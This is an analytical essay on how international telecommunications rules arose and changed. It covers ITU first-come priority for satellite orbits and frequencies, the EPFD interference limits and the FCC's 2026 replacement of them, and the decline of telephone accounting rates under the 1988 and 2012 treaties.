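Only governments hold international rights to frequencies and orbital positions, so a company that wants either must persuade a government to file for it. The most valuable positions are geostationary. A geostationary satellite circles about 35,800 kilometres above the equator once a day, so it seems to stand still and a dish on the ground can point at it permanently. Getting protection for one takes five steps:

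1. Allocation. World radio conferences divide the spectrum into bands and allocate each band to one or more services, such as broadcasting, air navigation or fixed links through satellites. A government can claim protection only for a use that matches the allocation.
2. Filing. The government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau the satellite's planned position, frequencies, power and coverage. The date on which the Bureau receives the complete filing fixes its place in the queue.
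3. Coordination. The Bureau publishes the filing and identifies earlier filers whose satellites the new one might disturb. The newcomer must seek agreement from each of them.
4. Recording. The government notifies the Bureau of the final details, and the Bureau enters them in the Master International Frequency Register. Other countries must then avoid harmful interference with the recorded use.
5. Bringing into use. Within seven years of filing, the government must have a satellite at the position, able to use the frequencies, for 90 days in a row. If it does not, the Bureau cancels the entry.

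One country might file for an orbital position at 100 degrees east, and two years later another might file for 102 degrees on the same frequencies. In the Ku band, which satellite television uses heavily, the ITU presumes that interference is negligible only beyond 6 degrees of separation, so the later filer has to negotiate. It may have to lower its power, and its customers may then need larger dishes. If the two had filed in the opposite order, the other country would have been at this disadvantage. When talks fail, the later filer can still have its satellite recorded, but it must remove any harmful interference to the earlier one. The ITU cannot fine anyone, but governments mostly comply because they want others to respect their own entries.

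### How early registration became a right

In 1927, delegates from about eighty countries met in Washington and divided the frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 60 megahertz among types of radio service. Within each band, a government could assign any frequency to any station that did not interfere with another country's services. It reported the assignment to the bureau in Berne, which published a list. The treaty gave earlier stations no right of priority, but new stations had to avoid disturbing existing ones, so an early date on the Berne list became evidence of a claim. American broadcasters similarly claimed the channels they had occupied first. Governments soon registered frequencies they were not using.

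By 1947, when governments met in Atlantic City, the list was a poor guide to what was on the air, so the delegates asked a temporary board to draw up a new one based on engineering and each country's needs. The board worked in Geneva from 1948 to 1950. High frequencies carry signals across oceans, and governments asked for far more of them than existed, because a country that asked for less could expect to receive less. The board could not reconcile the requests. In 1950 President Truman called the scarcity of frequencies the most pressing communications problem of the time, according to *Allocation of the Radio Spectrum*, a 1993 law-review note. In 1951 governments abandoned the attempt at a complete plan for high frequencies and agreed to move stations gradually.

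The attempt to assign frequencies by need nearly ended priority by date. Governments had agreed on this alternative and staffed it, but they fell back on dates largely because dates are easier to check than needs. The Atlantic City conference had also created a permanent International Frequency Registration Board, which examined each new notice for interference with uses already on record and so turned earlier users' informal advantage into a legal status.

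Priority rewards first movers in two ways, which the economist Harvey Levin described before the orbit conferences of the 1980s. According to Levin's *Latecomer Cost Handicap*, the newcomer usually pays to redesign its system around the incumbent's. When the best bands fill up, newcomers must also use higher frequencies, where rain weakens signals more and manufacturers sell less equipment. The Ku band could in principle require six times the power of the C band, the lowest of the main satellite bands. Among 29 American domestic satellites, the four in the Ku band cost an average of $930,000 per transponder (relay channel) per year, against $386,000 for the 25 in the C band. Another estimate put the penalty at 30 per cent at most. Rain also made the Ku band less attractive to developing countries, many of which are in the tropics.

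Waiting had some benefits. Levin reported that the real cost of an American domestic transponder fell from $500,000 to $280,000 a year between 1972 and 1982, and that latecomers could benefit from technology that others had paid to develop. He had not yet tested which effect was larger. But cheaper satellites would not help a country that could no longer find a usable orbital position, and governments that feared this had a reason to claim positions early.

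### The challenge from developing countries

Decolonisation gave newly independent countries votes at the ITU before they had satellites of their own. A 1971 conference resolved that registering a satellite's frequencies should not give a country permanent priority, and in 1973 the ITU's members wrote into their convention that the geostationary orbit was a limited natural resource to which countries should have equitable access. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries went further and claimed sovereignty over the stretches of orbit above them, but the space powers rejected the claim.

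The developing countries mainly proposed planning the orbit in advance, so that every country would have a position whether or not it could yet launch a satellite. In 1977 a conference in Geneva did this for satellites that broadcast television directly to homes. It gave nearly every country in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania a position and usually four or five channels. The Americas adopted their own plan in 1983.

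Opponents of planning said it would freeze technology, and the 1977 plan gave their argument some support. Its designers assumed analogue television and home dishes about 90 centimetres across. Receivers improved, and in 1988 the Luxembourg company SES launched its first Astra satellite, which sent television to smaller dishes using frequencies allocated to fixed links, outside the plan. Much of European satellite television developed this way, while many of the plan's orbital positions stayed empty.

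In 1982 several developing countries proposed at a United Nations space conference that certain developed countries move from the C band to higher frequencies. Levin reports that developed countries resisted strongly, to protect their investments, and that Brazil arranged the proposal's withdrawal. An ITU conference took up the broader question in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988. The delegates guaranteed every country at least one orbital position for national coverage, with 800 megahertz of spectrum in each direction, in bands that few satellites then used. They kept first-come priority in the C, Ku and Ka bands where operators had already invested, with somewhat better consultation procedures.

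The conference reopened the priority rule because delegates had a mandate to consider replacing it. The result was layering, in which delegates added a planned system but left the old one in force where it mattered most commercially. Krasner's account explains that division fairly well. The developing countries had enough votes to put the issue on the agenda, but the countries with satellites could have ignored a plan that took their positions away. Krasner's account explains less well why the countries with satellites conceded 800 megahertz at all.

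The reserved positions have had some value. The plan for fixed links survives as Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations, and GSOA, a trade association of satellite operators, told the British regulator Ofcom that it was little used in Europe but highly important to developing countries. But priority has come to matter within the plans too. Countries can add further systems to them, and in the broadcasting plan a government that fails to answer a coordination request in time counts as having agreed. In this way, newer systems weakened the protection of many unused positions, many of them African. In 2019 governments created a special procedure for the worst-affected countries to obtain replacement positions.

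States that joined the ITU after the plan was made had a similar problem because they had no position in it. One option before the 2023 world conference would have let their requests for a national position go ahead of requests for additional systems already in the queue. GSOA called this unreasonable and preferred to give new members the special privileges that countries without a system in the plan already had.

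### Filings for satellites that nobody built

Until the late 1990s a government could file for an orbital position at little cost and hold it for up to nine years. Satellites that existed only as filings became known as paper satellites. The best-known case is Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people that had no satellites of its own. Between 1988 and 1990 it filed for 16 geostationary positions, which it planned to rent out. Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, objected. Tonga cut its claim to six positions and leased some to foreign operators, and in 1993 it quarrelled with Indonesia over one at 134 degrees east.

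Tonga was speculating in a shared resource, as its critics said, but it was using the existing rules. Richer countries had also received their orbital positions free and made money from them. The episode showed other governments that a filing had market value even without a satellite.

Governments responded by attaching conditions to priority. In 1997 they shortened the time limit to seven years and required filers to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch provider. The ITU later began charging for filings and cancelling those that were not paid for. The 90-day rule dates from 2012. SES, now one of the largest satellite operators, opposes reopening it at the 2027 conference because the rule rests on a "delicate compromise".

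Constellations of low-orbit satellites created a larger loophole, because a government could secure the rights to a constellation of thousands by launching one satellite. In 2019 governments added deployment deadlines for constellations in the main broadband bands. Operators must deploy 10 per cent of their satellites within two years of the end of the seven-year period, half within five and all within seven.

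An operator that misses a deadline loses part of its claim. If a government files for 10,000 satellites and its operator has 600 in orbit after nine years, the constellation is limited to ten times that number, or 6,000. If the operator has 2,000 in orbit after twelve years, the limit falls to twice that, or 4,000. After fourteen years, the operator keeps the rights only to what it has launched.

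These deadlines make it harder to hold spectrum by filing alone. They also favour companies that can launch quickly, which replaces one early-mover advantage with another. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for an orbital data centre made up of one million satellites (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX's 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*). If the 2019 deadlines applied to a filing of that size, SpaceX would need 100,000 satellites in orbit within nine years. Few operators could meet that deadline, but one that did would hold a very large claim.

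### Power limits between satellites in different orbits

Filing dates matter less between geostationary satellites and those in other orbits. Under Article 22 of the Radio Regulations, a satellite in any other orbit must not cause unacceptable interference to geostationary satellites in the main communication and broadcasting services, and cannot claim protection from them, even if its government filed first. Interference can occur when a low-orbit satellite passes close to the line between a geostationary satellite and a dish pointed at it, because the dish then picks up both signals.

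In the 1990s several companies proposed low-orbit satellite systems that would reuse geostationary frequencies. The rule against "unacceptable" interference with geostationary satellites was too vague to guide satellite design, so the world radiocommunication conferences of 1997 and 2000 set numerical limits. A low-orbit operator that complies with these limits has met its obligation and need not negotiate with most geostationary operators.

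The limits restrict equivalent power flux density, or EPFD. To calculate it, engineers add up the power arriving from all the satellites in a low-orbit system, counting each signal only as far as the dish picks up signals from that direction:

EPFD = 10 × log₁₀ (F₁g₁ + F₂g₂ + … + Fₙgₙ)

F is the power that each satellite delivers per square metre within a fixed slice of frequency. The weight g is the dish's sensitivity in that satellite's direction, as a fraction of its sensitivity straight ahead. If two satellites deliver equal power, and g is 1/100 for one near the line along which the dish points and 1/10,000 for one far from it, the first accounts for 99 per cent of the weighted total.

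An operator can therefore comply by lowering its power, by stopping transmissions from satellites within some angle of the geostationary arc, or by using fewer satellites at once to serve the same place on the same frequency. Each method reduces capacity. The limits are curves that set how high the EPFD may go for a given share of the time, with separate curves for different dish sizes.

#### A frozen number: 3.5 systems

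To set the interference limit for a single low-orbit system, engineers had to decide how much interference all such systems could cause together and how many systems there would be. They set the total at 10 per cent of a geostationary link's allowed outage time and assumed 3.5 systems, according to ITU's *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2023), a submission by seven Pacific island states to that year's world conference.

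If a link may be out of service for 0.1 per cent of the year, or 526 minutes, then ten per cent of that gives all low-orbit systems together about 53 minutes. Dividing by 3.5 leaves 15 minutes a year for each system. The engineers then modelled many different links to convert such time shares into power levels.

The limits of 2000 are still based on 3.5 systems, just as a compute threshold in an AI law stays where legislators set it while the technology changes. If only one system operates, it can use its 15 minutes of allowed interference, and the other 38 go unused. If seven systems each used their full share, the total interference would be twice what the engineers intended. A separate rule caps the total, but governments have not settled how several operators would share the cuts needed to stay under it, according to the FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026),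 the order that replaced the limits in the United States. The Bureau also tests each filing on its own, so a company with several filings can count as several systems.

For two decades the guess of 3.5 systems looked too high, but it may turn out to be closer than it seemed. SpaceX's Starlink, Amazon's constellation and OneWeb now operate or are growing in these bands, and Chinese companies are launching their own constellations. By the 2030s, 3.5 could be too low.

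#### The other assumptions

Other assumptions have held up less well. The Pacific states said that engineers based the limits on low-orbit systems, none of which ever operated. The engineers also considered only short interruptions, not a steady low level of interference. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, says the parties could reach consensus only on short-term protection.

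For steady interference, the Pacific states started from an ITU recommendation that allows the combined interference from all low-orbit systems to reach 25 per cent of the receiver's own background noise. Dividing by 3.5 gives about 7 per cent per system, or −11.5 decibels. They calculated that the limits keep steady interference well below that level. Some geostationary operators wanted a stricter figure of −17.6 decibels, about 1.7 per cent. Even against that figure, the proposal put the unused margin at up to 5 to 16 decibels, depending on the band, a factor of about 3 to 40.

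The ITU's test software also makes cautious assumptions. It models a geostationary dish that is relatively sensitive to signals from the side, and assumes a constellation always serves a customer from the satellite in the worst position, often the one closest to the geostationary arc. The FCC cites a study in which the assumed emissions of a system passing the test were up to 30 decibels (a factor of 1,000) below the limit in part of the Ka band.

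But the mistakes do not all favour geostationary operators. The Pacific states noted that engineers had left small terminals out of the original studies. ViaSat (2016), a geostationary operator, told the FCC that the ITU had adopted its provisions "long ago" for a very different environment, and that low-orbit systems operating at the limits could cause significant interference in the Ka band. The company has since become one of the limits' main defenders.

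### Who wants the limits changed

SpaceX and Amazon want to replace the limits, and the US government supports them. The main defenders are geostationary operators, including Viasat, SES and the Spanish company Hispasat. But low-orbit operators disagree about the limits. Communications Daily's *Satellite Spectrum Sharing Changes Have Supporters and Detractors* (2025) reports that Eutelsat and OneWeb, the low-orbit constellation it owns, both called complaints about the limits overblown. In the same article, Viasat argued that weaker limits would let the largest low-orbit operators shift costs onto smaller ones as well as onto geostationary networks. OneWeb may stand to lose more from Starlink's growth than it would gain from using more power itself.

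SES, which operates about 90 geostationary satellites and about 30 in medium orbits, takes a position in between. In slides on the 2027 conference, it proposed keeping the EPFD method and the existing Ku-band limits but redefining the Ka-band ones, because nobody could explain why the limits were much stricter in the upper part of the Ka band than in the lower part. SES defends the method by arguing that geostationary operators need to know in advance how much interference to expect, since a satellite fixed over the equator cannot steer around it as a low-orbit operator can.

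In its strongest reply, the FCC compares the EPFD limits with the protection geostationary satellites get from one another. To keep interference between them as low as the limits require, two geostationary satellites would have to sit at least 25 degrees apart in the Ku band and 46 degrees apart in the Ka band. The ITU presumes negligible interference beyond 6 degrees in the Ku band and 8 in the Ka band, and the FCC uses a spacing of 2 degrees. SES objects that two fixed satellites are a poor guide to the effects of thousands of moving ones. This objection is partly valid for short bursts of interference, but it does not explain so large a gap.

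#### What the change would gain and cost

According to the FCC, the limits in effect allowed a low-orbit system to use one satellite at a time for a given area and frequency, and new rules could allow up to eight. It estimates that this would increase capacity in that area by 100 to 700 per cent. The Pacific states also put the possible gain at up to eight times. These figures apply where many customers share one area, not to the total traffic a constellation could carry. A study in the FCC's record found that a constellation that needed 462 satellites under the old limits would need 360 under new ones for the same coverage.

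Viasat answers that low-orbit companies already provide a good service within the limits, as their growth shows. Opponents' figures mostly concern what geostationary customers would lose, and the FCC's record contains measurements and simulations on both sides:

| Study | Satellites per area and frequency | Angle kept clear of the geostationary arc | Effect on geostationary links |
|---|---|---|---|
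| SpaceX field test, Ku band | 8 | 4° | Less than about 0.7% of data throughput lost |
| Amazon simulation, higher power | 4 | 3° | At most 1.27% of throughput lost |
| Amazon simulation, lower power | 8 | 2° | At most 2.72% of throughput lost |
| Simulation of Starlink, New York, Ka band | 40 | 4° | Outage time up by 0.171% of the year |
| Simulation of Amazon's system, New Mexico, Ka band | 16 | 6° | Outage time up by 0.01% of the year |
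| Simulation of Amazon's system, New Mexico, Ka band | 16 | 2° | Outage time up by 1.37% of the year |

The added outage depends heavily on the settings. In the last two rows, moving the satellites 4 degrees closer to the arc raised it from under an hour a year to about five days. The FCC reasoned that such results show which settings an operator may not use, since each operator must prove that it meets the new criteria.

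Eutelsat made a sharper objection, that a limit on average throughput loss can miss short periods of much higher loss. In its example, a customer loses 13.62 per cent of throughput for about 15 minutes a day. This adds only about 0.14 percentage points to the daily average loss, so a 3 per cent limit on the average would not prevent it. The FCC replied that the example assumes full demand on both systems at once and a poorly chosen dish, and that another commenter had failed to reproduce it.

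SpaceX ran the field tests itself. They covered only the Ku band and less than a full year of rain, and the dish was at the centre of the geostationary beam, where reception is best. No opponent submitted measurements of its own. The evidence supports at least a doubling of capacity, which needs only one more satellite at a time. The eightfold figure is plausible in the Ku band but depends heavily on tests by the company that would gain most from it.

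### The 2023 conference and the American exit

At the world conference in Dubai in late 2023, a group from the Americas proposed a review of the limits for the next conference, with ten governments signing, including the United States. Pacific states made a similar proposal, and its sponsors included Tonga, which had earlier become known for claiming geostationary positions. Delegates did not adopt the review but invited the ITU's study groups to examine the limits and report the results to the 2027 conference "without any regulatory consequences". *WRC 2027 Agenda Item Details*, a guide from the software company Transfinite, quotes this wording and calls the issue the hottest topic of the 2027 conference.

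The delegates also barred the studies from agenda item 9.1, a usual way for technical work to lead to a later decision. Communications Daily's *Satellite EPFD Fight Expected Before FCC and During WRC-27 Prep* (2024) quoted a description of that item as "a back door" to the next agenda. The defenders of the limits thus used procedure to protect them, without having to win the technical argument.

The United States then acted alone. In April 2025 the FCC granted a SpaceX petition to review the limits. In January 2026 it gave SpaceX a waiver to operate in the United States with eight satellites at a time and a 4-degree angle, and Amazon received a similar waiver in February. On 30 April 2026 the FCC adopted new rules, most of which took effect on 13 July. Low-orbit and geostationary operators must first try in good faith to agree on protection. Where they cannot, the low-orbit operator must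 show that it meets these criteria on a set of reference links:

- It reduces the average throughput of links that adjust their data rate to conditions by no more than 3 per cent.
- It adds no more than 0.1 per cent of the year to a link's outage time.
- For links that cannot adjust, such as television broadcasts to many places at once, its interference stays below −10.5 decibels relative to the receiver's noise for 80 per cent of the time.
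- Its satellites do not transmit within 3 degrees of the geostationary arc, as seen from the receiving dish.

The new outage criterion is nominally much looser. For the link in the earlier example, 0.1 per cent of the year is 526 minutes, 35 times the 15 minutes on which the old limits were based. The FCC expects the actual effect to be far smaller, because the 3 per cent criterion is usually the stricter limit and because links that need high reliability use dishes less sensitive to interference from the side. The FCC set no limit on the combined effect of several systems. SES warns that the new outage criterion would permanently cap the quality that geostationary services can offer.

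The United States did this without breaking the treaty, because the Radio Regulations let a government allow EPFD above the limits on its own territory. That exception was in the rules before anyone had much use for it. The FCC still requires operators to respect the limits in neighbouring countries, which modern satellites can do because their beams are narrow.

### What comes before the 2027 conference

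The next world conference meets in Shanghai in October and November 2027. A formal revision of the limits is not on its agenda, but delegates will receive the studies and recommend the agenda for the following conference. Reformers are therefore more likely to seek a decision to revise the limits in the early 2030s, unless enough governments agree in Shanghai to set aside the 2023 decision.

Neenan (2026) reports in *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC* that in November 2026 American officials settled their positions earlier than usual and planned to promote the FCC's sharing rules abroad. They have a strong reason to seek a treaty change even after acting at home. Kane and Scherer (2026) note in *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, written for a Washington think tank that favours reform, that many countries copy ITU rules directly into their own law. Starlink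 therefore needs either a new treaty text or many separate national exceptions. A group of African states submitted its own study of the limits in April 2026, so the debate is no longer only between American companies and their European rivals.

Procedure could again decide the result. Calabrese (2026) told a US Senate committee that the chair and host of the 2023 conference had kept American delegates out of some of the final negotiating sessions, and warned that China would have similar advantages in Shanghai. This is one side's account, and the Americans did not get what they wanted in 2023.

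The companies' roles are also beginning to change, since SpaceX now has a large system to protect. In August 2026 it asked the FCC to block a Viasat satellite, arguing that the satellite would interfere with Starlink, according to SmallSat News (2026).

### The five questions

#### The priority rule

1. **What alternatives were open?** Governments seriously tried two. Between 1947 and 1951 they attempted to build a new frequency list from stated needs, and between 1977 and 1988 they planned orbital positions for every country. The second attempt succeeded in some bands and never came close in the bands that operators already used.

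2. **How long did the choice take, and how long did it last?** The rule had no single founding moment. It grew from an informal practice after 1927 into a formal status after 1947, which took 20 years, and it has lasted another 79. That ratio of about 4 to 1 is far below the 37 to 1 of the Berlin treaty, so the rule is a poor example of a critical juncture.

3. **What reinforced it?** Incumbents built satellites and sold dishes for their positions, and latecomers had to design around them. A newcomer that completed coordination then gained a place in the queue that it wanted to keep. Interference is a constant cause of the need for a register, but it does not require the register to favour early dates.

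4. **What reopened it?** New states gained a majority of votes and feared that the good positions would run out. Later changes came from abuse of the rule, first through paper satellites and then through constellations that a government could claim with one launch. In each case governments made priority harder to obtain and left it in place.

5. **What survived?** Date order still governs coordination in the unplanned bands, and it has entered the planned ones through additional systems. The reserved positions survive in the treaty, although some lost much of their value before 2019.

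#### The power limits

1. **What alternatives were open?** In 2000 governments could have relied on negotiation between operators, as they did between geostationary satellites, or included long-term interference in the criteria. CCIA's account suggests that they left the second out for lack of agreement. In 2019 they adopted criteria based on lost throughput for higher bands, which shows that a workable alternative existed by then.

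2. **How long did the choice take, and how long did it last?** It took three years, from 1997 to 2000, and the international limits have lasted 26 so far, a ratio of about 9 to 1. In the United States they stopped being compulsory after the same 26 years.

3. **What reinforced it?** Geostationary operators designed their links around the limits, and the ITU built its tests and software around them. For about fifteen years hardly anyone wanted to operate large constellations in these bands, so the limits cost little and had few opponents. Part of their long life is therefore a sign of disuse and not of lock-in.

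4. **What reopened it?** Cheap launches and thousands of new satellites made the limits expensive for companies with a powerful government behind them. This fits Krasner's view that rules change when technology shifts power. The 2023 conference does not fit it so well, because the United States and its partners failed to obtain even a formal review. That episode was a near miss.

5. **What survived?** The text of the limits is unchanged, and so is the older duty not to cause unacceptable interference. In the United States an operator can now choose the new criteria in place of the limits, by a route that the treaty itself allowed. Elsewhere the limits still bind, unless a government makes its own exception.

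## International telephone payments and the 1988 telecommunications treaty

Radio needs shared rules because signals interfere. International telephone calls do not interfere, but two companies have to work together to complete each one, and usually only one of them collects money from the caller. For most of the twentieth century, national telephone monopolies shared that money through a system adapted from telegraph tariffs. The system largely disappeared between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, but the treaty that describes it, the International Telecommunication Regulations of 1988, is still in force.

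### From telegrams to telephone minutes

At the Paris conference of 1865 that founded the ITU, twenty governments had to decide how to share the price of a telegram that crossed several countries. They set a charge in francs for each country on the route. The office that accepted the telegram collected the total from the sender, and the governments then kept accounts of what they owed one another and paid only the difference. Telephone administrations took over the idea of mutual accounts and came to use three prices:

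- The collection charge is what a caller pays to the telephone company at home. Each country set its own.
- The accounting rate is a price per minute for handling the whole call, which the companies at the two ends agree between them.
- The settlement rate is the part of the accounting rate that the company where the call starts pays to the company that completes it. It was nearly always half.

Suppose two companies agree on an accounting rate of $1.00 a minute, so the settlement rate is $0.50. The first company sends 100 million minutes in a year and receives 40 million. It owes $50 million and is owed $20 million, so it pays the difference of $30 million. If the settlement rate falls to $0.15 and the traffic stays the same, it pays $9 million.

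Governments knew of a simpler method. Under the postal treaty of 1874, each postal service kept the money from the stamps it sold and delivered foreign letters without charge, on the assumption that most letters receive a reply. This lasted until 1971, when postal services that received much more mail than they sent began to charge for the imbalance.

### Who gained, and why the system lasted

A high settlement rate discouraged both companies from cutting prices, even when traffic between them was balanced. If each sent 100 million minutes, the payments canceled out whether the rate was $0.50 or $5.00 a minute. But if one company cut its prices and attracted ten million extra outgoing minutes, it would owe the other $5 million at the $0.50 rate. Two monopolies with balanced traffic could therefore both keep their prices high without either making a net payment to the other.

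The gains grew as costs fell. The first transatlantic telephone cable, laid in 1956, could at first carry 36 calls at once, while the first fibre-optic one, opened in 1988, could carry about 40,000. Companies reduced accounting rates much more slowly than their costs fell. If a company received 50 cents a minute for completing a call and spent 5 cents a minute to do so, it made 45 cents on each incoming minute. Many developing countries had far more incoming than outgoing calls, and for them this was among the easiest ways to earn foreign currency. Some governments used the money to build telephone networks, and others put it into the general budget.

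Callers, many of them migrants telephoning their families, paid for this. They had no seat at the negotiations, and they could not switch to another supplier while each country had only one telephone company.

The system was also hard to leave. A company could not lower a rate without the consent of its partner at the other end, which might be earning most of its profit from that rate. The ITU's committees, where the same monopolies sat, published standard accounting methods and discouraged companies from carrying public calls over leased private lines. American regulators strengthened the system too. To prevent a foreign monopoly from playing American companies off against each other, the FCC required them all to pay the same rate on a route and to accept incoming calls in proportion to the calls they sent. This protected the companies but left each of them little reason to negotiate a better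 deal of its own.

Pierson's account of lock-in fits this system better than Arthur's. Learning and set-up costs mattered little, since an accounting agreement is easy to rewrite. The system lasted because those with the authority to change it benefited from it.

### Competition and bypass

The United States broke up AT&T's domestic monopoly in 1984, and rivals such as MCI and Sprint began to compete with AT&T on international calls. Britain and Japan also opened their markets to some competition in the mid-1980s. Prices fell in these countries, so people there made more calls to countries where prices had not fallen, and the settlement deficit grew. In the earlier example, if lower prices raise the first company's outgoing traffic from 100 million to 150 million minutes, its payment rises from $30 million to $55 million. American companies' net payments abroad rose from about $1 billion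 in 1985 to $5.4 billion in 1996, double the 1990 figure. The FCC estimated that at least three-quarters of the 1996 sum was in excess of the cost of providing the service.

Entrepreneurs found ways round the high prices, including call-back. A customer abroad dialled an American number and hung up before anyone answered. A computer there rang back and offered an American line, so the customer paid American prices. Suppose a foreign monopoly charged $2.50 a minute and kept $2.00 after paying $0.50 in settlement to the American side. If its customer switched to call-back, the monopoly received only $0.50 a minute, for completing a call from the United States, and was $1.50 worse off. The American side went from receiving $0.50 a minute to paying $0.50, so its settlement balance worsened by $1.00, the full accounting rate.

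The FCC approved call-back in 1994, even though it increased the deficit the FCC was complaining about. Many governments banned call-back, and in the same year the ITU's members adopted a resolution on what they called alternative calling procedures. ITU (2026) still lists that resolution, which was revised in 2022.

Some companies also sent calls through a third country that had a lower settlement rate with the destination. Others carried calls over leased lines, connected them to the public network at the far end as if they were local, and paid no settlement. These forms of bypass worked best on routes where the official price was furthest above cost.

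### The benchmark order of 1997

In August 1997 the FCC ordered American companies to stop paying settlement rates above set limits, which it called benchmarks. The limits and deadlines depended on the income of the country at the other end:

| Country group | Highest settlement rate per minute | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High income | $0.15 | January 1999 |
| Upper middle income | $0.19 | January 2000 |
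| Lower middle income | $0.19 | January 2001 |
| Low income | $0.23 | January 2002 |
| Fewer than one telephone line per 100 people | By income, usually $0.23 | January 2003 |

The FCC calculated these limits from foreign companies' published prices for the three parts of an incoming call: the international line, the international exchange and the domestic network. It used prices because the companies had not supplied cost data, and argued that this favoured them, since their prices were probably above cost.

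The British company Cable & Wireless, which ran telephone monopolies in many small countries, challenged the order in an American court along with many foreign governments and operators. They argued that the FCC had no power to set the income of foreign companies and that the 1988 treaty left accounting rates to mutual agreement. The FCC answered that it was regulating only what American companies could pay, and that companies could still negotiate any rate up to the limit. The court upheld the order in January 1999. The FCC's reading of its own powers was sound, but a limit imposed by one side does not quite fit the phrase "mutual agreement".

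The political objections were stronger. Governments at the ITU were already discussing lower rates, and in 1992 they had recommended that accounting rates follow costs. Developing countries said they needed time to replace the income. In the earlier example, a fall in the rate from $0.50 to $0.15 costs the receiving company $21 million a year, and its surplus of incoming minutes would have to rise from 60 million to 200 million to restore the original $30 million. The FCC's deadlines of up to five years partly met this objection, but American policy had also helped create the deficit by permitting call-back.

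The order had a large effect. The average settlement rate that American companies paid fell by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2002, and on many routes the new rates were well below the benchmarks. A second provision helped by giving foreign monopolies that wanted to enter the American market a reason to accept the benchmarks early. A foreign company could not use an American subsidiary to carry calls to its home market until it accepted the benchmark rate there.

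### The World Trade Organization agreement

On 15 February 1997, six months before the FCC's order, 69 governments concluded an agreement on basic telecommunications at the World Trade Organization (WTO). They promised to open their markets, to differing degrees and by different dates, and the agreement took effect in February 1998. Most also accepted regulatory principles that required a dominant telephone company to let competitors connect to its network at prices based on cost, under a regulator independent of any operator.

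The agreement did not abolish accounting rates. Several countries that depended on the income, including India and Pakistan, reserved the right to charge different rates to different partners, and the negotiators informally agreed that nobody would bring a case over such differences for the time being. But once a country has several telephone companies, a foreign partner can ask each for a price. It can also set up its own subsidiary there and pay only the domestic connection charge, perhaps a few cents a minute, so an accounting rate of $1.00 cannot last long.

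A dispute with Mexico showed that the principles could be enforced. Mexico had opened its market but let its dominant company, Telmex, negotiate a single rate for incoming calls on behalf of all operators. The United States complained, and in 2004 a WTO panel found that Mexico had not ensured connection at cost-based prices. Mexico then changed its rules.

### Internet calling

Software for making calls over the internet went on sale in 1995, and Skype launched in 2003 with free calls between its users. By 2013 these calls accounted for more than 200 billion international minutes a year, compared with about 550 billion on the world's telephone networks. No company paid a settlement rate on the Skype calls, because the data travelled over internet connections that each user had already paid for.

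Internet calls came too late to start the collapse, since the benchmarks were in force and settlement rates had dropped sharply before Skype existed. But they made recovery much harder. In 2012 Pakistan's operators, with government approval, pooled their incoming calls and raised the price of completing one from about 2 cents to nearly 9. The FCC told American companies in 2013 not to pay the increase. Many callers had already moved to illegal routes or to the internet, and Pakistan soon abandoned the scheme.

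### Power, technology and ideas

This case is good evidence for Krasner's view that rules follow power. The United States, which sent the most calls, refused to keep paying the old rates, and other countries complied because they wanted its traffic. But it had been the largest source of calls for decades, and in the 1980s it enforced the old system against its own companies. By 1997 the American government's aims had changed, but its power had not suddenly grown.

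In Soifer's terms, falling costs and cheap computers were only a permissive condition. They made call-back and leased-line resale possible, but they do not explain why governments allowed these services. Costs had been falling since 1956, and for thirty years the monopolies had kept much of the savings.

The new idea was that telephone service was an ordinary business in which companies could compete, and that an international call was a form of trade. The British, American and Japanese governments acted on this idea in the 1980s, before most of the bypass methods existed. By 1997, American companies paid telephone companies in some competitive countries, such as Sweden and Britain, less than 10 cents a minute without any order from the FCC. This is the best evidence that competition would have ended the system between rich countries even without American pressure. In poorer countries with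 monopolies, American pressure probably brought the change forward by several years.

Ideas and interests are hard to separate, though. Large American banks and manufacturers, which spent heavily on international calls, had lobbied for competition, and American telephone companies expected to win customers abroad. Peter Cowhey, a political scientist who had written sceptically about explanations based on power alone, was a senior FCC official during the campaign for benchmarks.

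### The treaty of 1988

The accounting system had always rested mostly on contracts between companies, but a treaty described its principles. In December 1988, governments met in Melbourne to combine the older telegraph and telephone regulations into one short text. Some wanted it to cover every company that offered international services. The United States, Britain and others, which had begun to license competitors, feared this would extend rules written for monopolies to computer networks and private lines.

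The delegates compromised. Under Article 6, administrations "shall by mutual agreement" set accounting rates and revise them in line with costs. Under Article 9, governments could let companies make special arrangements outside those rules. Countries with competitive markets used Article 9, and its successor in a later text, for more and more of their traffic, without having to break or amend the treaty. The Article 6 rule stayed the same but covered a shrinking share of the world's calls, a simple case of drift.

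#### Two versions since Dubai

In 2006 the ITU's members decided to review the 1988 text, and in December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise it. They had little trouble agreeing on payments. The new text made commercial agreements the normal method and kept accounting rates for those that still used them. An association of European telephone companies also wanted internet companies to pay for the delivery of their traffic, much as callers' telephone companies had paid settlement rates, but governments did not adopt the idea.

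The dispute was about the internet. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to cover security, unsolicited bulk messages and some aspects of internet governance. The United States and many European governments thought such clauses could justify censorship or give governments control over privately run networks. Late in the conference, delegates voted 77 to 33 for a clause on states' access to international telecommunication services, and the American delegation then announced that it would not sign. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did.

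The new text took effect in 2015 for the countries that accepted it. The 1988 text still applies between those countries and the rest, so which treaty applies to a call depends on the countries at each end. Each side had hoped for a single text, but governments ended up with two treaties.

#### Three rounds of review

The reviews continued under Resolution 146, the ITU's standing instruction on the subject. Expert groups met four times in 2017 and 2018, six times between 2019 and 2022, and six more between 2023 and 2026. The 2018 resolution was titled *Periodic review and revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations*. *Periodic review of the International Telecommunication Regulations* (2022) drops "and revision" and calls for a further report in 2026, but does not commit anyone to a new text.

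That report, ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), records almost no agreement. One group of members, which opposes revising the treaty, surveyed operators in its region and found none that used the regulations. A bloc of mostly former Soviet states, which wants a revised treaty, found that operators in its region did apply them, either by naming them in contracts or by following their provisions without naming them. The surveys also counted different things, since the first looked for operators that used the text and the second included indirect use. According to some members, leading network operators believe that the vast majority of operators worldwide now rely on commercial arrangements.

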